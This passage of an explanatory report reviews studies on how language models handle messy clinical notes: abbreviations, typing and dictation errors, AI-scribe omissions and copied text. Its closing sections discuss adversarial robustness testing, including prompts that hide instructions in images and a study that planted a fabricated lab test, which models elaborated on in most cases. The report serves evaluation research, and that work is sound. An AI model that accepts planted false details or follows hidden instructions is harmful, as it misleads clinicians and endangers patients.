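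Asking for clarification can also introduce errors. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a system that asks clinicians about gaps in AI-drafted documentation. Clarification recovered most of the performance lost when the researchers removed or paraphrased details of orders. On real data, though, 1,834 of 21,309 rounds of clarification (9%) made the result worse. In 39% of those rounds, the system asked about something the draft or transcript already settled. In 40%, the reply added nothing new, but the system rewrote the document anyway. A reply about "MS" should therefore change only the entry that contains the abbreviation.

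### The same vital signs in different styles

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models handle the same numbers in different styles of note. Its benchmark, ClinicNumRobBench, uses vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure from 200 patients in MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III, with one to 50 sets of readings per patient. The team presented each patient's history as a structured list of labelled fields, as a series of identically worded sentences, and in phrasings taken from real notes, which often use abbreviations and omit units.

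The paper tested 17 LLMs with questions built from 42 templates. The models had to look up a value, do a calculation, find when a reading peaked or first crossed a threshold, or count abnormal readings. The paper reports 1,624 questions in total, but its counts for the separate tasks add up to 1,424. The table shows accuracy on the structured list and then on the note-style version.

| Model | Look up | Calculate | Compare | Count |
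|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% → 98.8% | 97.3% → 93.5% | 86.7% → 72.2% | 78.6% → 62.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% → 96.3% | 96.7% → 92.5% | 95.3% → 83.0% | 82.6% → 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% → 96.3% | 96.0% → 92.2% | 93.7% → 79.4% | 73.6% → 61.7% |

These models could still find a single reading in a note-style history, but they made many more mistakes when they had to go through all the readings. Some of the extra mistakes may come from the test itself. The note-style histories were about twice as long as the structured ones, and only 96 of the 100 converted samples the researchers checked were correct. If each set of readings has a 4% chance of a conversion error, a history with ten sets has a 34% chance of containing at least one.

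To separate the causes, Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the identically worded sentences. They tested 14 of the models, using only the counting questions. The first column of figures is the plain average across the 14.

| Change to the sentences | Average of 14 models | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 82.1% | 43.8% |
| Abbreviated names | 43.0% | 80.8% | 33.3% |
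| No units | 45.1% | 81.8% | 39.8% |
| Abbreviated names and no units | 41.6% | 79.2% | 30.8% |
| Different punctuation | 44.6% | 81.1% | 39.3% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that abbreviations and missing units cause most of the errors and that punctuation hardly matters. The averages support their conclusion about abbreviations. But removing the units lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points, slightly less than the 1.8 points lost by changing the punctuation, and with 201 questions one point is only about two answers. Their explanation also fits weak models better than strong ones. GPT-4.1-mini lost three points from abbreviations and missing units together but more than ten from the full note-style version, so most of its loss must have had other causes.

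Missing units are easy to infer for vital signs. "BP 120/70" can hardly mean anything but millimetres of mercury, whereas "MS 4" could be milligrams of one drug or grams of another. So the small loss here is no reason to think that models cope well with doses that lack units.

The benchmark also suggests that further training on medical text can make a model worse with numbers. On the structured list, MediPhi got 22% of the calculations right, compared with 76% for Phi-3.5-mini, the general model it came from. MedGemma 4B answered 2% of the comparison questions correctly, compared with 63% for Gemma 3 4B. Other factors may explain part of these gaps. The published results for Phi-3.5-mini used its reasoning mode, and the comparison questions required a date and time in an exact format, so a score near zero could partly reflect badly formatted answers.

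Medical training didn't always do harm. UltraMedical and HuatuoGPT-o1, both trained on worked reasoning, were better than their base model, Llama 3.1 8B, at comparing and counting structured readings. A hospital that trains a model on its own notes should then test how well the model handles numbers, as well as how well it resists attack.

### Abbreviations in exam cases and drug-safety scenarios

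Cai and colleagues at Amazon tested whether abbreviations affect diagnosis. They took 512 cases from MedQA, removed the multiple-choice options, and used software to replace words with abbreviations from a list compiled from clinical notes. Nine open models then diagnosed the original and abbreviated cases, three times each.

Accuracy fell by 3.0 to 3.9 percentage points for four of the nine models, all small or mid-sized. The researchers call these drops statistically significant, though none would remain so after a standard correction for nine comparisons. The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, lost 1.8 points, which could be due to chance, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout hardly changed. Since accuracy fell at least slightly for eight of the nine, abbreviations probably have a small effect, mainly on weaker models.

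Some of the abbreviated text is stranger than real notes. The software turned "two weeks" into "ll wks" and "she" into "sh". In the notes used to build the list, "phys" meant "physical" 99.4% of the time and "physician" 0.3%, but the software used it for both. Such substitutions could make the loss look larger than it would be on real notes.

An exam case contains many clues to one diagnosis, so a model can misunderstand several abbreviations and still get the answer. But in a medication list, a single misread abbreviation can mean a wrong drug. DeepSeek-R1's steady score therefore doesn't show that it would read "MS" correctly in an order.

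Ambiguous abbreviations like "MS" are also a problem in drug safety. In *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026) tested several systems on 500 invented scenarios involving risks such as drug interactions and unsafe doses. They altered the scenarios by reordering the text and shortening how doses were written, by removing facts such as lab results, and by replacing clear drug and condition names with ambiguous abbreviations. The abbreviations reduced every system's performance the most.

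Abdullah and colleagues don't report how large that loss was on its own. All the changes together reduced the share of safe answers from 90.8% to 84.2% for their own 7-billion-parameter model, and by 9.4 points for a system that looks up reference documents. The software that judged safety had also guided their model's training, and the scenarios weren't real notes. The result is therefore better evidence about which kind of mess matters most than about how often a hospital's assistant would give unsafe advice.

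### Writing abbreviations out first

One remedy is to expand every abbreviation before the main model reads the note. *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* (Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known attempt. The Google team used software to replace medical terms with abbreviations in public web pages about health, then trained models to restore the original wording. This gave them plenty of training examples without using patients' notes.

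Their largest model found and correctly expanded 92% to 97% of abbreviations in four sets of clinical text. Among the abbreviations it tried to expand, it was right on more than 99% of those with only one meaning and 94% to 97% of ambiguous ones. It also correctly interpreted all five uses of "ms" in a demonstration sentence, as the title "Ms", multiple sclerosis, morphine sulfate, musculoskeletal and mental status.

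On 30 short passages, the model scored 97.6% and three physicians averaged 88.7%. Much of that gap came from abbreviations the physicians didn't expand. Their instructions were to expand only those they were reasonably confident about, and they sometimes skipped familiar ones such as "cm". The expansions they did write were right 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the model. Leaving "cm" unexpanded does no harm in a hospital, so the overall scores exaggerate the model's advantage.

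*ACE-ICD* (2025) describes later work that also tried general LLMs with few or no training examples. Even a system with high accuracy on each abbreviation can make errors in most notes. If it expands 96% of abbreviations correctly and its errors are independent, a note with 38 abbreviations has a 79% chance of at least one wrong expansion, though many of these errors would be harmless.

Expanding abbreviations can also help only slightly when software reads the note. *Automatically disambiguating medical acronyms with ontology-aware deep learning* (2021) reports a test of a model that predicted from a children's hospital's emergency notes whether the patient had received, for example, a forearm X-ray. Expanding the abbreviations raised its accuracy from 78.09% to 78.51%. A current LLM already knows most common abbreviations, so it might gain even less, except on local shorthand such as "n3".

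Expanding an abbreviation wrongly does more damage than leaving it alone. Suppose the software turns "MS 4 IV given" into "morphine sulfate 4 mg IV given" when the patient was given magnesium. The main model receives a clear sentence, and nothing in it would trigger a request for clarification. As with the misread ciprofloxacin, the dose would pass a range check, and the doctor who reviews the draft would see nothing odd.

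Abdullah and colleagues describe the same danger with "ASA", which can mean aspirin or the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale of fitness for surgery. Once the software has picked a meaning, later safety checks rely on it and can't detect whether it is wrong. They might check for drug interactions with aspirin that the patient never took.

*Asclepius* (2026), an agent that works in a simulated hospital, expands shorthand in drug and test orders in a way that can produce the wrong order. It first checks 464 fixed mappings, such as "CBC" to "complete blood count". If none fits, it takes the catalogue item closest in meaning, provided the similarity score is above 0.3, where identical meanings score 1. It then confirms that the simulator offers the item, which catches orders for things that don't exist but not orders for the wrong drug. Fixed mappings also ignore context, so an entry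 for "MS" would produce the same drug on the labour ward as in the emergency department.

A safer approach is to expand only the abbreviations that have one meaning in that department, and to keep the original beside the expansion. The coding tool that uses department information keeps the original by writing the full phrase followed by the abbreviation in brackets. An ambiguous entry should reach the main model as the doctor wrote it, with a note of the possible meanings. The draft medication list would then read "MS 4 IV: morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate? Unit missing", and the doctor would have to find out the drug and the unit before signing. This takes longer than approving a tidy entry, so the assistant should ask only about entries like this one, and not about "BP" or "cm".

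## Typing errors, missing facts and copied text in rushed notes

The defects of rushed notes differ in how much of the writer's meaning survives. A reader can at least ask about an ambiguous "MS", but when a hurried doctor forgets to record an allergy, the note may look complete. The table lists the defects roughly from least to most damaging.

| Defect | Example | What a reader can recover from the note |
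|---|---|---|
| Spacing and typing errors | "atenalol  50 mg once dialy" | Usually everything |
| Informal or hesitant wording | "my chest feels sort of tight, maybe it's nothing" | The facts, though the tone can mislead |
| Dictation errors | "fifteen" becomes "fifty" | Often nothing, because the result looks normal |
| Omissions | No mention of a penicillin allergy | Nothing |
| Outdated copied text | Last year's medication list, with a drug the patient has stopped | A wrong answer, unless the dates give it away |
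| Contradictions | The list includes atenolol, but today's entry records that the patient stopped it | Two answers, with no sure way to choose |

There are exceptions to this order. A slipped decimal point is only a typing error, but it can do more harm than most omissions.

### Why a model can read "metfromin"

Older text software often looked up each word in a fixed list and treated a misspelled one as unknown. An LLM's tokenizer instead splits text into fragments, ranging from whole common words to single characters, so it can represent any string. It might split "metfromin", a misspelling of the diabetes drug metformin, into "met", "from" and "in". None of these fragments refers to a drug, but the model processes them together with the rest of the line. If the line continues "500 mg twice daily for diabetes", few words other than metformin fit. The model's training text also contains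 many misspellings in familiar contexts.

This works because the misspelling keeps most of the information and the surrounding words supply the rest. It can fail when a typing error produces another valid entry. If a doctor types "hypotension" (low blood pressure) but means "hypertension", there is no misspelling for the model to correct.

When a note omits a fact, there are no fragments of text from which to recover it. Suppose one patient in ten is allergic to penicillin, and a note doesn't mention allergies. The model's best estimate of this patient's risk of allergy is about 10%, the same as for any other patient, and skill with language can't improve it. That is above the 5% threshold used earlier, so the assistant should ask about allergies instead of writing "no penicillin allergy".

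### Misspelled, sound-alike and removed words

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, compared the effects of misspelled and missing words on a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older and much smaller model that sorts text into categories. All three models identified the sentiment of tweets and matched medical abstracts to a type of disease, and the GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes. The team misspelled words, replaced them with others that sound similar, such as "decease" for "disease", or removed them, each at three levels of severity.

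They report 270 comparisons with the unaltered text. Performance improved in 14% of these and fell by less than 5% in another 42%. In 5.6%, it fell by more than half, a drop they call catastrophic. The 270 comparisons come from only 72 tests, because the team scored each test in three or four ways. The table counts each test once.

| Change to the text | Improved | Stable | Worse | Catastrophic |
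|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Removing words did the most damage, as one would expect if models use the remaining text to repair errors. But some removals were extreme, because the team took out only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. If a ten-word sentence had five such words, removing 50% of its words would leave only words like "the" and "of". In a real note, a doctor is more likely to leave out one whole fact and write the rest normally.

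The study also provides little evidence about clinical notes. Of the 15 catastrophic results among the 270 comparisons, 12 came from the tweets and none from the questions about notes. That gives only limited reassurance, because the scores for those questions measured how closely each answer matched a reference answer. An answer with 500 mg in place of 50 mg would still match almost perfectly.

Some of the improvements are doubtful too. Joshi and colleagues describe an abstract about gallbladder cancer that their dataset labels as a digestive disease. The model first classed it as a tumour, which counted as wrong. It gave the expected answer after the team altered words such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", because the alteration obscured the most important word in the text.

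### Spacing, tone and treatment advice

Small changes in writing had more worrying effects in *The Medium is the Message*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025). They took 61 cancer cases with questions from patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, and altered each one in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. Four models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, answered the patients. The team recorded whether each answer advised managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or other medical resource.

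Models can give different answers to the same question, so the team subtracted the changes that occurred when they reran the original text. The table shows the remaining changes for five of the alterations, in percentage points averaged over the models.

| Change to the text | Advice on managing at home changed | Advice on seeing a clinician changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
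| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |

Colourful wording, with exclamations such as "wow" and words such as "really", had the largest effect. The team used a model to write the hesitant and colourful versions, so some of those versions may differ from the originals in more than tone. That can't explain the results for spaces, typing errors and lower case, because the team made those changes with simple text-editing rules.

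The effects also differed by gender. With extra spaces in the text, the models made about 7% more errors for female than for male patients. Advice about managing at home often changed more for men, but the models more often wrongly told women to manage at home. Similar gaps appeared when the team removed all signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed.

Advice about what to do may be more sensitive to wording than a diagnosis is. In Harada's tests of three small open models, changes in wording shifted the probabilities of possible actions more than those of possible diagnoses, for every model and set-up. For gpt-oss 20B, the shift was about twice as large. A test that checks only diagnoses could therefore miss much of this sensitivity.

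In the MIT study, though, the alterations also made diagnosis less accurate. Gourabathina and colleagues asked their four models to diagnose 1,333 exam-style and skin-disease cases, and accuracy fell by about 7%. It fell by 7.5% when a model read the whole case at once and by 7.6% when it questioned a simulated patient, so conversation made almost no difference, although the team argues that it makes the problem worse. Changes as different as added exclamation marks, all capitals and a swapped gender each lowered accuracy by between 5% and 9%. Losses this similar could have a common cause in how the team ran the altered cases, so they are weak evidence about typing errors in particular.

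### How accuracy can hold steady while decisions change

On the cancer cases and Reddit questions, overall accuracy didn't change, even though the models wrongly told more patients to manage at home. Both can be true because accuracy shows only the difference between new errors and newly corrected ones. For a yes-or-no question about $n$ patients,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{newly right} - \text{newly wrong}}{n}$$

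$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{newly right} + \text{newly wrong}}{n}$$

Suppose 1,000 patients write to a clinic and 500 of them need an appointment. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Clean messages | Messages with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Needs an appointment and gets one | 450 | 410 |
| Needs an appointment but is told to stay at home | 50 | 90 |
| Doesn't need an appointment but gets one | 150 | 110 |
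| Doesn't need an appointment and is told to stay at home | 350 | 390 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Here the typing errors make the model more likely to tell patients to stay at home, whether or not they need an appointment. It makes 40 fewer unnecessary appointments and 40 fewer necessary ones. Accuracy stays at 80%, so a clinic that tracked only accuracy would see no difference, but the advice changes for 80 patients, and the number who miss an appointment they need rises from 50 to 90.

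### Whether people react to wording in the same way

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. Both groups answered the same three questions about 800 texts, with three students reading each text. Some texts had altered gender or tone. Others were exam-style cases that GPT-4 had turned into a conversation between doctor and patient, or into a summary of such a conversation.

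The team concludes that models are more sensitive to gender and tone, while people are more sensitive to AI-written text. When students read a summary instead of the original case, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and tests or other resources about 20% less often. The models almost never recommended managing at home, whatever they read, and their average recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have left out or played down symptoms. If so, the students had good reason to change their advice, and the models' steadiness doesn't show that they understood the summaries better.

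This habit also weakens the evidence on tone. The team measured steadiness by mutual information, which shows how well the answer to one version of a case predicts the answer to another. Mutual information is always low for a reader who nearly always gives the same answer. A model that says yes in 2% of cases and never changes an answer scores 0.14 bits. Someone who says yes in 40% of cases and changes a quarter of all answers, equally in both directions, scores 0.17 bits and so appears steadier. *The Medium is the Message* counts changed answers directly, which makes it better evidence that tone affects models, although it has no human comparison.

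The human results come from medical students, who may react differently from experienced clinicians. No student saw two versions of the same case, so the results mix the effects of wording with differences between students.

### Dictation errors

Speech software makes different mistakes from a typist because it usually outputs correctly spelled words. In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function*, O’Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) had one person read out 100 published surgical case reports, averaging 329 words, and ran the recordings through eight systems. They counted an error as clinically significant if it changed the meaning in a way that wasn't obvious and could affect care.

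| System | Transcripts with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Medical Transcribe | 68% | 145 |
| Dragon Medical One | 68% | 177 |
| Tortus | 62% | 143 |
| Heidi Health | 54% | 89 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 53% | 89 |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 48% | 87 |
| Whisper | 44% | 77 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe, corrected by GPT-5 | 30% | 42 |

The two systems with the highest error rates are both sold for medical use, so a medical label does not guarantee better transcription. For four of the systems, each additional 100 words roughly tripled the odds of a significant error. The test used a single speaker in a controlled setting, without background noise or interruptions, so error rates could be higher in a busy clinic. But surgical case reports probably contain more technical terms than most clinic notes, which could make error rates lower in a clinic.

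In the last row, GPT-5 corrected the transcripts produced by GPT-4o Transcribe. It fixed 51 of the 89 significant errors but added four, including one that changed "malformation" to "malignant". It could turn "flucocytosine" back into flucloxacillin, an antibiotic, because the first isn't a real drug and the second fitted the infection in the report. It left "6%" where the speaker had read "60%", since nothing in the text showed that the number was wrong.

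A person with access to the recording can do much better. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) measured errors in 217 notes dictated with older software. The error rate was 7.4% in the software's version, 0.4% after a transcriptionist had edited it and 0.3% after the doctor had checked and signed it. About 6% of the software's errors and 9% of those left by the transcriptionist were clinically significant. The transcriptionists removed roughly nine in ten of the significant errors, compared with about half for GPT-5. The two studies used different software and definitions, but the gap may partly be because a transcriptionist can replay an unclear number, while GPT-5 received only the text. A hospital that replaces transcriptionists with an LLM may lose this check against the recording.

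### What AI scribes leave out

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, so it can leave out facts in addition to those the people in the room omit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot in 2024 at a Californian health system. The 31 participating doctors created 7,545 notes with a scribe and rated 356 of the drafts.

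Omissions were the most common problem, affecting 18% of the drafts. Another 11.5% contained something nobody had discussed, and 9.3% misreported or misattributed something that was discussed. The doctors judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, and a later reader would have had no reason to suspect the omission.

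These rates matter most if doctors sign drafts without checking them. Of the 960 notes with editing data, doctors left 15% unchanged. If unchanged drafts contain serious errors as often as the rest, about 0.8% of all notes, or around 60 of the 7,545, would enter the record unedited with a serious error. The true number of notes entering the record with a serious error could be lower, because doctors are more likely to leave a good draft alone, or higher, because a doctor can edit a draft and still miss the error. The error rates are also uncertain because the doctors were volunteers who rated notes of their own visits.

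Some mistakes are easy to catch. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), Dutch-speaking cardiologists describe a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. Other mistakes look like normal entries. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) used simulated medication histories to test a scribe that processed video as well as audio. It got 46 of 2,160 items wrong (2%), including a strength recorded as 160 mg instead of 145 mg and a prawn allergy recorded as "nil known". Clinicians may be less likely to question "nil known" than a blank allergy field, because it suggests that someone has already asked.

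AI scribes also pass on other people's omissions. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors. The scribes carried 55% and 60% of all the errors into the note, and 67% and 78% of the omissions. Errors in interpreting the patient's speech reached the note far more often than errors in interpreting the clinician's, perhaps because the scribes could use the clinician's original words. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 errors, but a hospital shouldn't expect a scribe to notice what an interpreter missed.

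### Diagnosis with part of the information

A model may also have to give an opinion before anyone has collected all the facts. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases, revealing the information in stages. Each model first had to select the plausible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), and later chose tests, gave a final diagnosis and planned treatment.

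Models often failed more than 80% of the differential-diagnosis questions. With all the information, every model gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer when they should keep several possibilities open.

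The scoring exaggerates the gap between differential and final diagnosis. An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right on only about 20% of questions ($0.85^{10}$) and fail the other 80%. In a separate analysis of accuracy, the gap was about 21 percentage points.

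The two stages also differ in task as well as in the amount of information, since listing every plausible diagnosis is harder than naming the most likely one. To isolate the effect of missing facts, researchers would have to ask the same question with and without them. The team also left the models' optional reasoning settings off and did not test clinicians, who might fail many of the same questions under such strict scoring.

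According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), Hager and colleagues tested models on 2,400 real patient cases and found that the models were sensitive to the amount and order of the information they received.

Patients may not know which facts a model needs. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant received a written medical scenario and had to decide what might be wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

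When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models' responses included a relevant condition 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, this fell to between 66% and 73%. Participants included a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of their final answers, which was worse than the control group. Missing facts can explain only part of this drop, since many participants left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned.

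Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only some of the information needed. Only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Newer models may ask better questions, but they still depend on the patient's answers. An assistant that reads a finished note has less chance to get the missing information, unless it can ask the person who wrote the note.

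### Copied text and AI-written notes

Copying an old entry fills a gap, but the information may be out of date. Copying also makes the record longer, as do the summaries that AI tools now add. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, studied what happens when other models later process these longer records. They inserted extra text into the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III until it made up as much as half of each record. Seven models then summarized each patient's stay, and the researchers compared these summaries with the ones doctors had written.

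Inserting AI-written summaries of earlier notes made the new summaries slightly worse. When the inserted summaries made up half the record, the main model's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with the same amount of copied text. That drop is about half the normal variation between runs, but all seven models scored lower on a measure of wording. Copied human text and template filler had little effect.

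The researchers also had a model reword the copied notes while keeping their content, and this made no difference. The loss therefore came from the content of the AI summaries, not their wording, perhaps because the summaries left out details or gave them the wrong emphasis.

The result for copied text is only partly reassuring because all the copied passages came from the same hospital stay. Most of the information was probably still correct or only a few days old, so the test doesn't show how a model would handle last year's medication list copied into today's note.

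The second experiment tested exaggerated diagnoses. A patient's repeated questions may be the only reason a doctor writes that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, but an AI tool may then record a recurrence as a possibility under consideration. Liu and colleagues imitated this by adding an unconfirmed diagnosis to an existing note. The main model included that diagnosis in its summary in 25% of cases when it often occurs alongside the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it rarely does. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 6% to 31% for the common pairings and from 3% to 24% for the rare ones.

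The models almost always kept the word "possible" or something similar, so they didn't turn the suggestion into a confirmed diagnosis, but it could still affect care. A clinician reviewed 24 of the main model's cases and considered 14 of the added diagnoses unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. General quality scores didn't reveal the problem, because one extra phrase hardly changes the score of a whole summary.

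In both experiments, the researchers added AI text only once, to records from before LLMs existed. In a real hospital, one model's summary may become another's source many times over. Small errors could then build up, or clinicians could correct them.

Copying also makes contradictions harder to resolve, because repetition looks like agreement. Suppose five earlier notes list atenolol and today's note records that the patient stopped taking it. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each old entry is 90% likely to be right about today, and that today's entry is 95% likely to be right. If five doctors had each checked with the patient, their entries would together favour atenolol by $9^5$, or 59,049, to 1. Today's entry favours the opposite conclusion by 19 to 1, which leaves odds of about 3,100 to 1 that the patient still takes the drug.

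If four of the five entries are copies, they add no evidence. The old notes then favour atenolol by only 9 to 1, and after today's entry is counted, the patient is about twice as likely to have stopped taking it as not. There is still a 32% chance that today's entry is wrong, so the assistant should show the doctor both versions and ask. The assistant needs the date of each entry and whether it is a copy, and it won't have this information if the hospital sends only the text of the notes.

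## Tests that mix deliberate attack with ordinary clinical error

Suppose a discharge letter says that a patient tolerates penicillin, although the patient had a severe reaction to it last year. The wording doesn't show whether the false statement is an honest mistake or a deception.

The two cases differ in how often such a letter arrives and whether someone chose the false statement. The share of letters that lead to a false output is the share that contain a false statement multiplied by the share of those statements that the model accepts. If ordinary mistakes affect 2% of letters and the model accepts 60% of those mistakes, 1.2% of letters lead to a false output. An attacker who targets one patient makes sure that the patient's letter contains a false statement and picks one that the model is likely to accept, so neither the 2% nor the 60% applies.

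A test that plants a false statement in every case measures only $a$, and only for the statements its designers chose. Estimating an everyday error rate also requires $f$ and a sample of real mistakes. Measuring resistance to attack requires searching for the false statements that most often mislead the model. Designers therefore have to state whether their test represents everyday error or deliberate attack.

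### How many tests resemble ordinary care

In a May 2026 review, Chang and colleagues called a study clinically plausible if a clinician could realistically give a model the same question or task in routine work. A study could qualify even if the information given to the model was wrong, because real notes contain mistakes. Of the 33 studies, 11 (33%) met this standard, 19 didn't, and three were mixed.

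Almost half of the studies (49%) used misleading prompts, which add confusing, incomplete or contradictory information to a plausible scenario. Another type, adversarial prompts, which are designed to exploit a weakness in the model, was used in 39%. Some studies used both. The table lists the three reasons for coding a study as implausible and the rules for borderline cases.

| Reason | Studies | Implausible | Plausible |
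|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misrepresentation | 15 | The prompt aims to deceive, for example by hiding instructions in an image or asking the model to explain why a wrong answer is right | A false statement that could come from faulty recall, a handover mistake or incomplete notes, in a request for clarification |
| Workflow violation | 3 | The input has a form that no clinical process produces, such as text cut into fragments | A gap that the note describes as "unknown" or "not documented" |
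| Attribute mutation | 1 | The test swaps a basic fact about the patient, such as sex, for no clinical reason | A correction or update that fits the patient's history |

Involving medical experts didn't guarantee a plausible test. Eight of the 19 studies that involved relevant experts had plausible tests, compared with three of the other 14. Chang and colleagues argue that attack tests and clinically plausible tests measure different things, and that evaluators need both.

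Each code applies to a whole study, which makes the scheme coarse. The MedPerturb study, for example, counts as an attribute mutation because it swapped patients' gender, although it also changed the tone and format of the text. The categories are also hard to separate. Misleading prompts belong, by definition, to a plausible scenario, yet 16 studies used them and Chang and colleagues coded five of those as implausible. One of the five was Safrai's 2024 study of whether small talk affects ChatGPT's medical advice. They coded it as intentional misrepresentation, even though patients and doctors often make small talk.

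The 33% also comes from a narrow selection of research. The search ended in September 2025, so it missed a year of newer work. Chang and colleagues excluded applications that only summarise information, though summarising is one of the main reasons hospitals give models messy notes. The review would not have included most of the studies of AI scribes and handwriting described earlier. Its search terms for PubMed, a medical database, included "adversarial", "red team" and "reliability", but nothing specific to handwriting, abbreviations or typing errors. The review is therefore good evidence that attack-style tests dominate the work that researchers call robustness testing, but it can't show how much testing of messy inputs exists overall.

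### The coding rules applied to a hidden symptom and an invented blood test

Vijayaraj (2025), in *Embeddings to Diagnosis*, altered clinical notes in several ways, including replacing symptoms and other key terms with a placeholder token. Chang and colleagues coded this as a workflow violation. Under their rules, the missing symptom would be plausible if the note said "not documented" instead. Vijayaraj defends the placeholders as similar to privacy redactions in real records, but those normally remove names and dates, not symptoms.

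A placeholder shows the model that something is missing and where, whereas a doctor who forgets to ask about chest pain leaves no such trace. Masking also lowered diagnostic accuracy more than Vijayaraj's other changes did, but at the highest setting it hid every medical term the software had found. Few human readers could make a diagnosis from what remained, so abstaining would often have been the right response.

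An invented blood test is harder to classify. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, put one fabricated detail into each of 300 simulated cases. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives the fictitious lab test "serum neurostatin" as an example. Chang and colleagues coded the study as intentional misrepresentation. But a non-existent term can also enter a note by accident, as happened when speech software transcribed flucloxacillin as "flucocytosine". If a doctor found "serum neurostatin" in a referral letter and asked the assistant what it was, the question would count as ordinary care under the rules.

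The rules are less clear about a mistake that nobody has noticed. They accept an accidental falsehood if the prompt seeks clarification, but a doctor who hasn't noticed the mistake will just ask for a summary of the note. That request supports clinical work, so it should count as plausible, but the borderline rule doesn't cover it explicitly.

### What one invented detail can measure

Omar and colleagues counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. With no cautionary prompt, the six models did this in 50% to 82% of cases. Adding one cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely words, did not significantly reduce failures.

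The paper's title calls these cases attacks, while Mount Sinai's announcement, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, describes the problem as misinformation in health settings. The results don't give a rate for either deliberate attacks or ordinary care. Nobody searched for the invented details that worked best, so an attacker could probably exceed the 66% acceptance rate. In ordinary care, most notes contain no invented tests. If one note in 1,000 did, a 66% acceptance rate would affect about one note in 1,500.

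Ordinary mistakes are also harder to detect than invented terms. A model can in principle recognise that serum neurostatin doesn't exist. But if a note wrongly gives a patient's atenolol dose as 100 mg, and nothing else in the record contradicts it, neither a model nor a doctor can tell that the dose is wrong. The acceptance rate for such mistakes could therefore be much higher than 66%, even if the model isn't at fault.

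The cautionary prompt may still be useful to a hospital concerned about garbled terms, since it prevented a third of the failures. But every case contained a fabricated detail, so a model that rejected every unfamiliar term would have had a perfect score, and the test couldn't show whether the prompt also made models treat real findings as doubtful.

A single hallucination rate also doesn't show how harmful the errors are. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested five models on 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. They object that the usual rate counts a fabricated citation the same as a fabricated treatment protocol, although the two would affect a clinician's actions differently.

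### False advice in discharge notes

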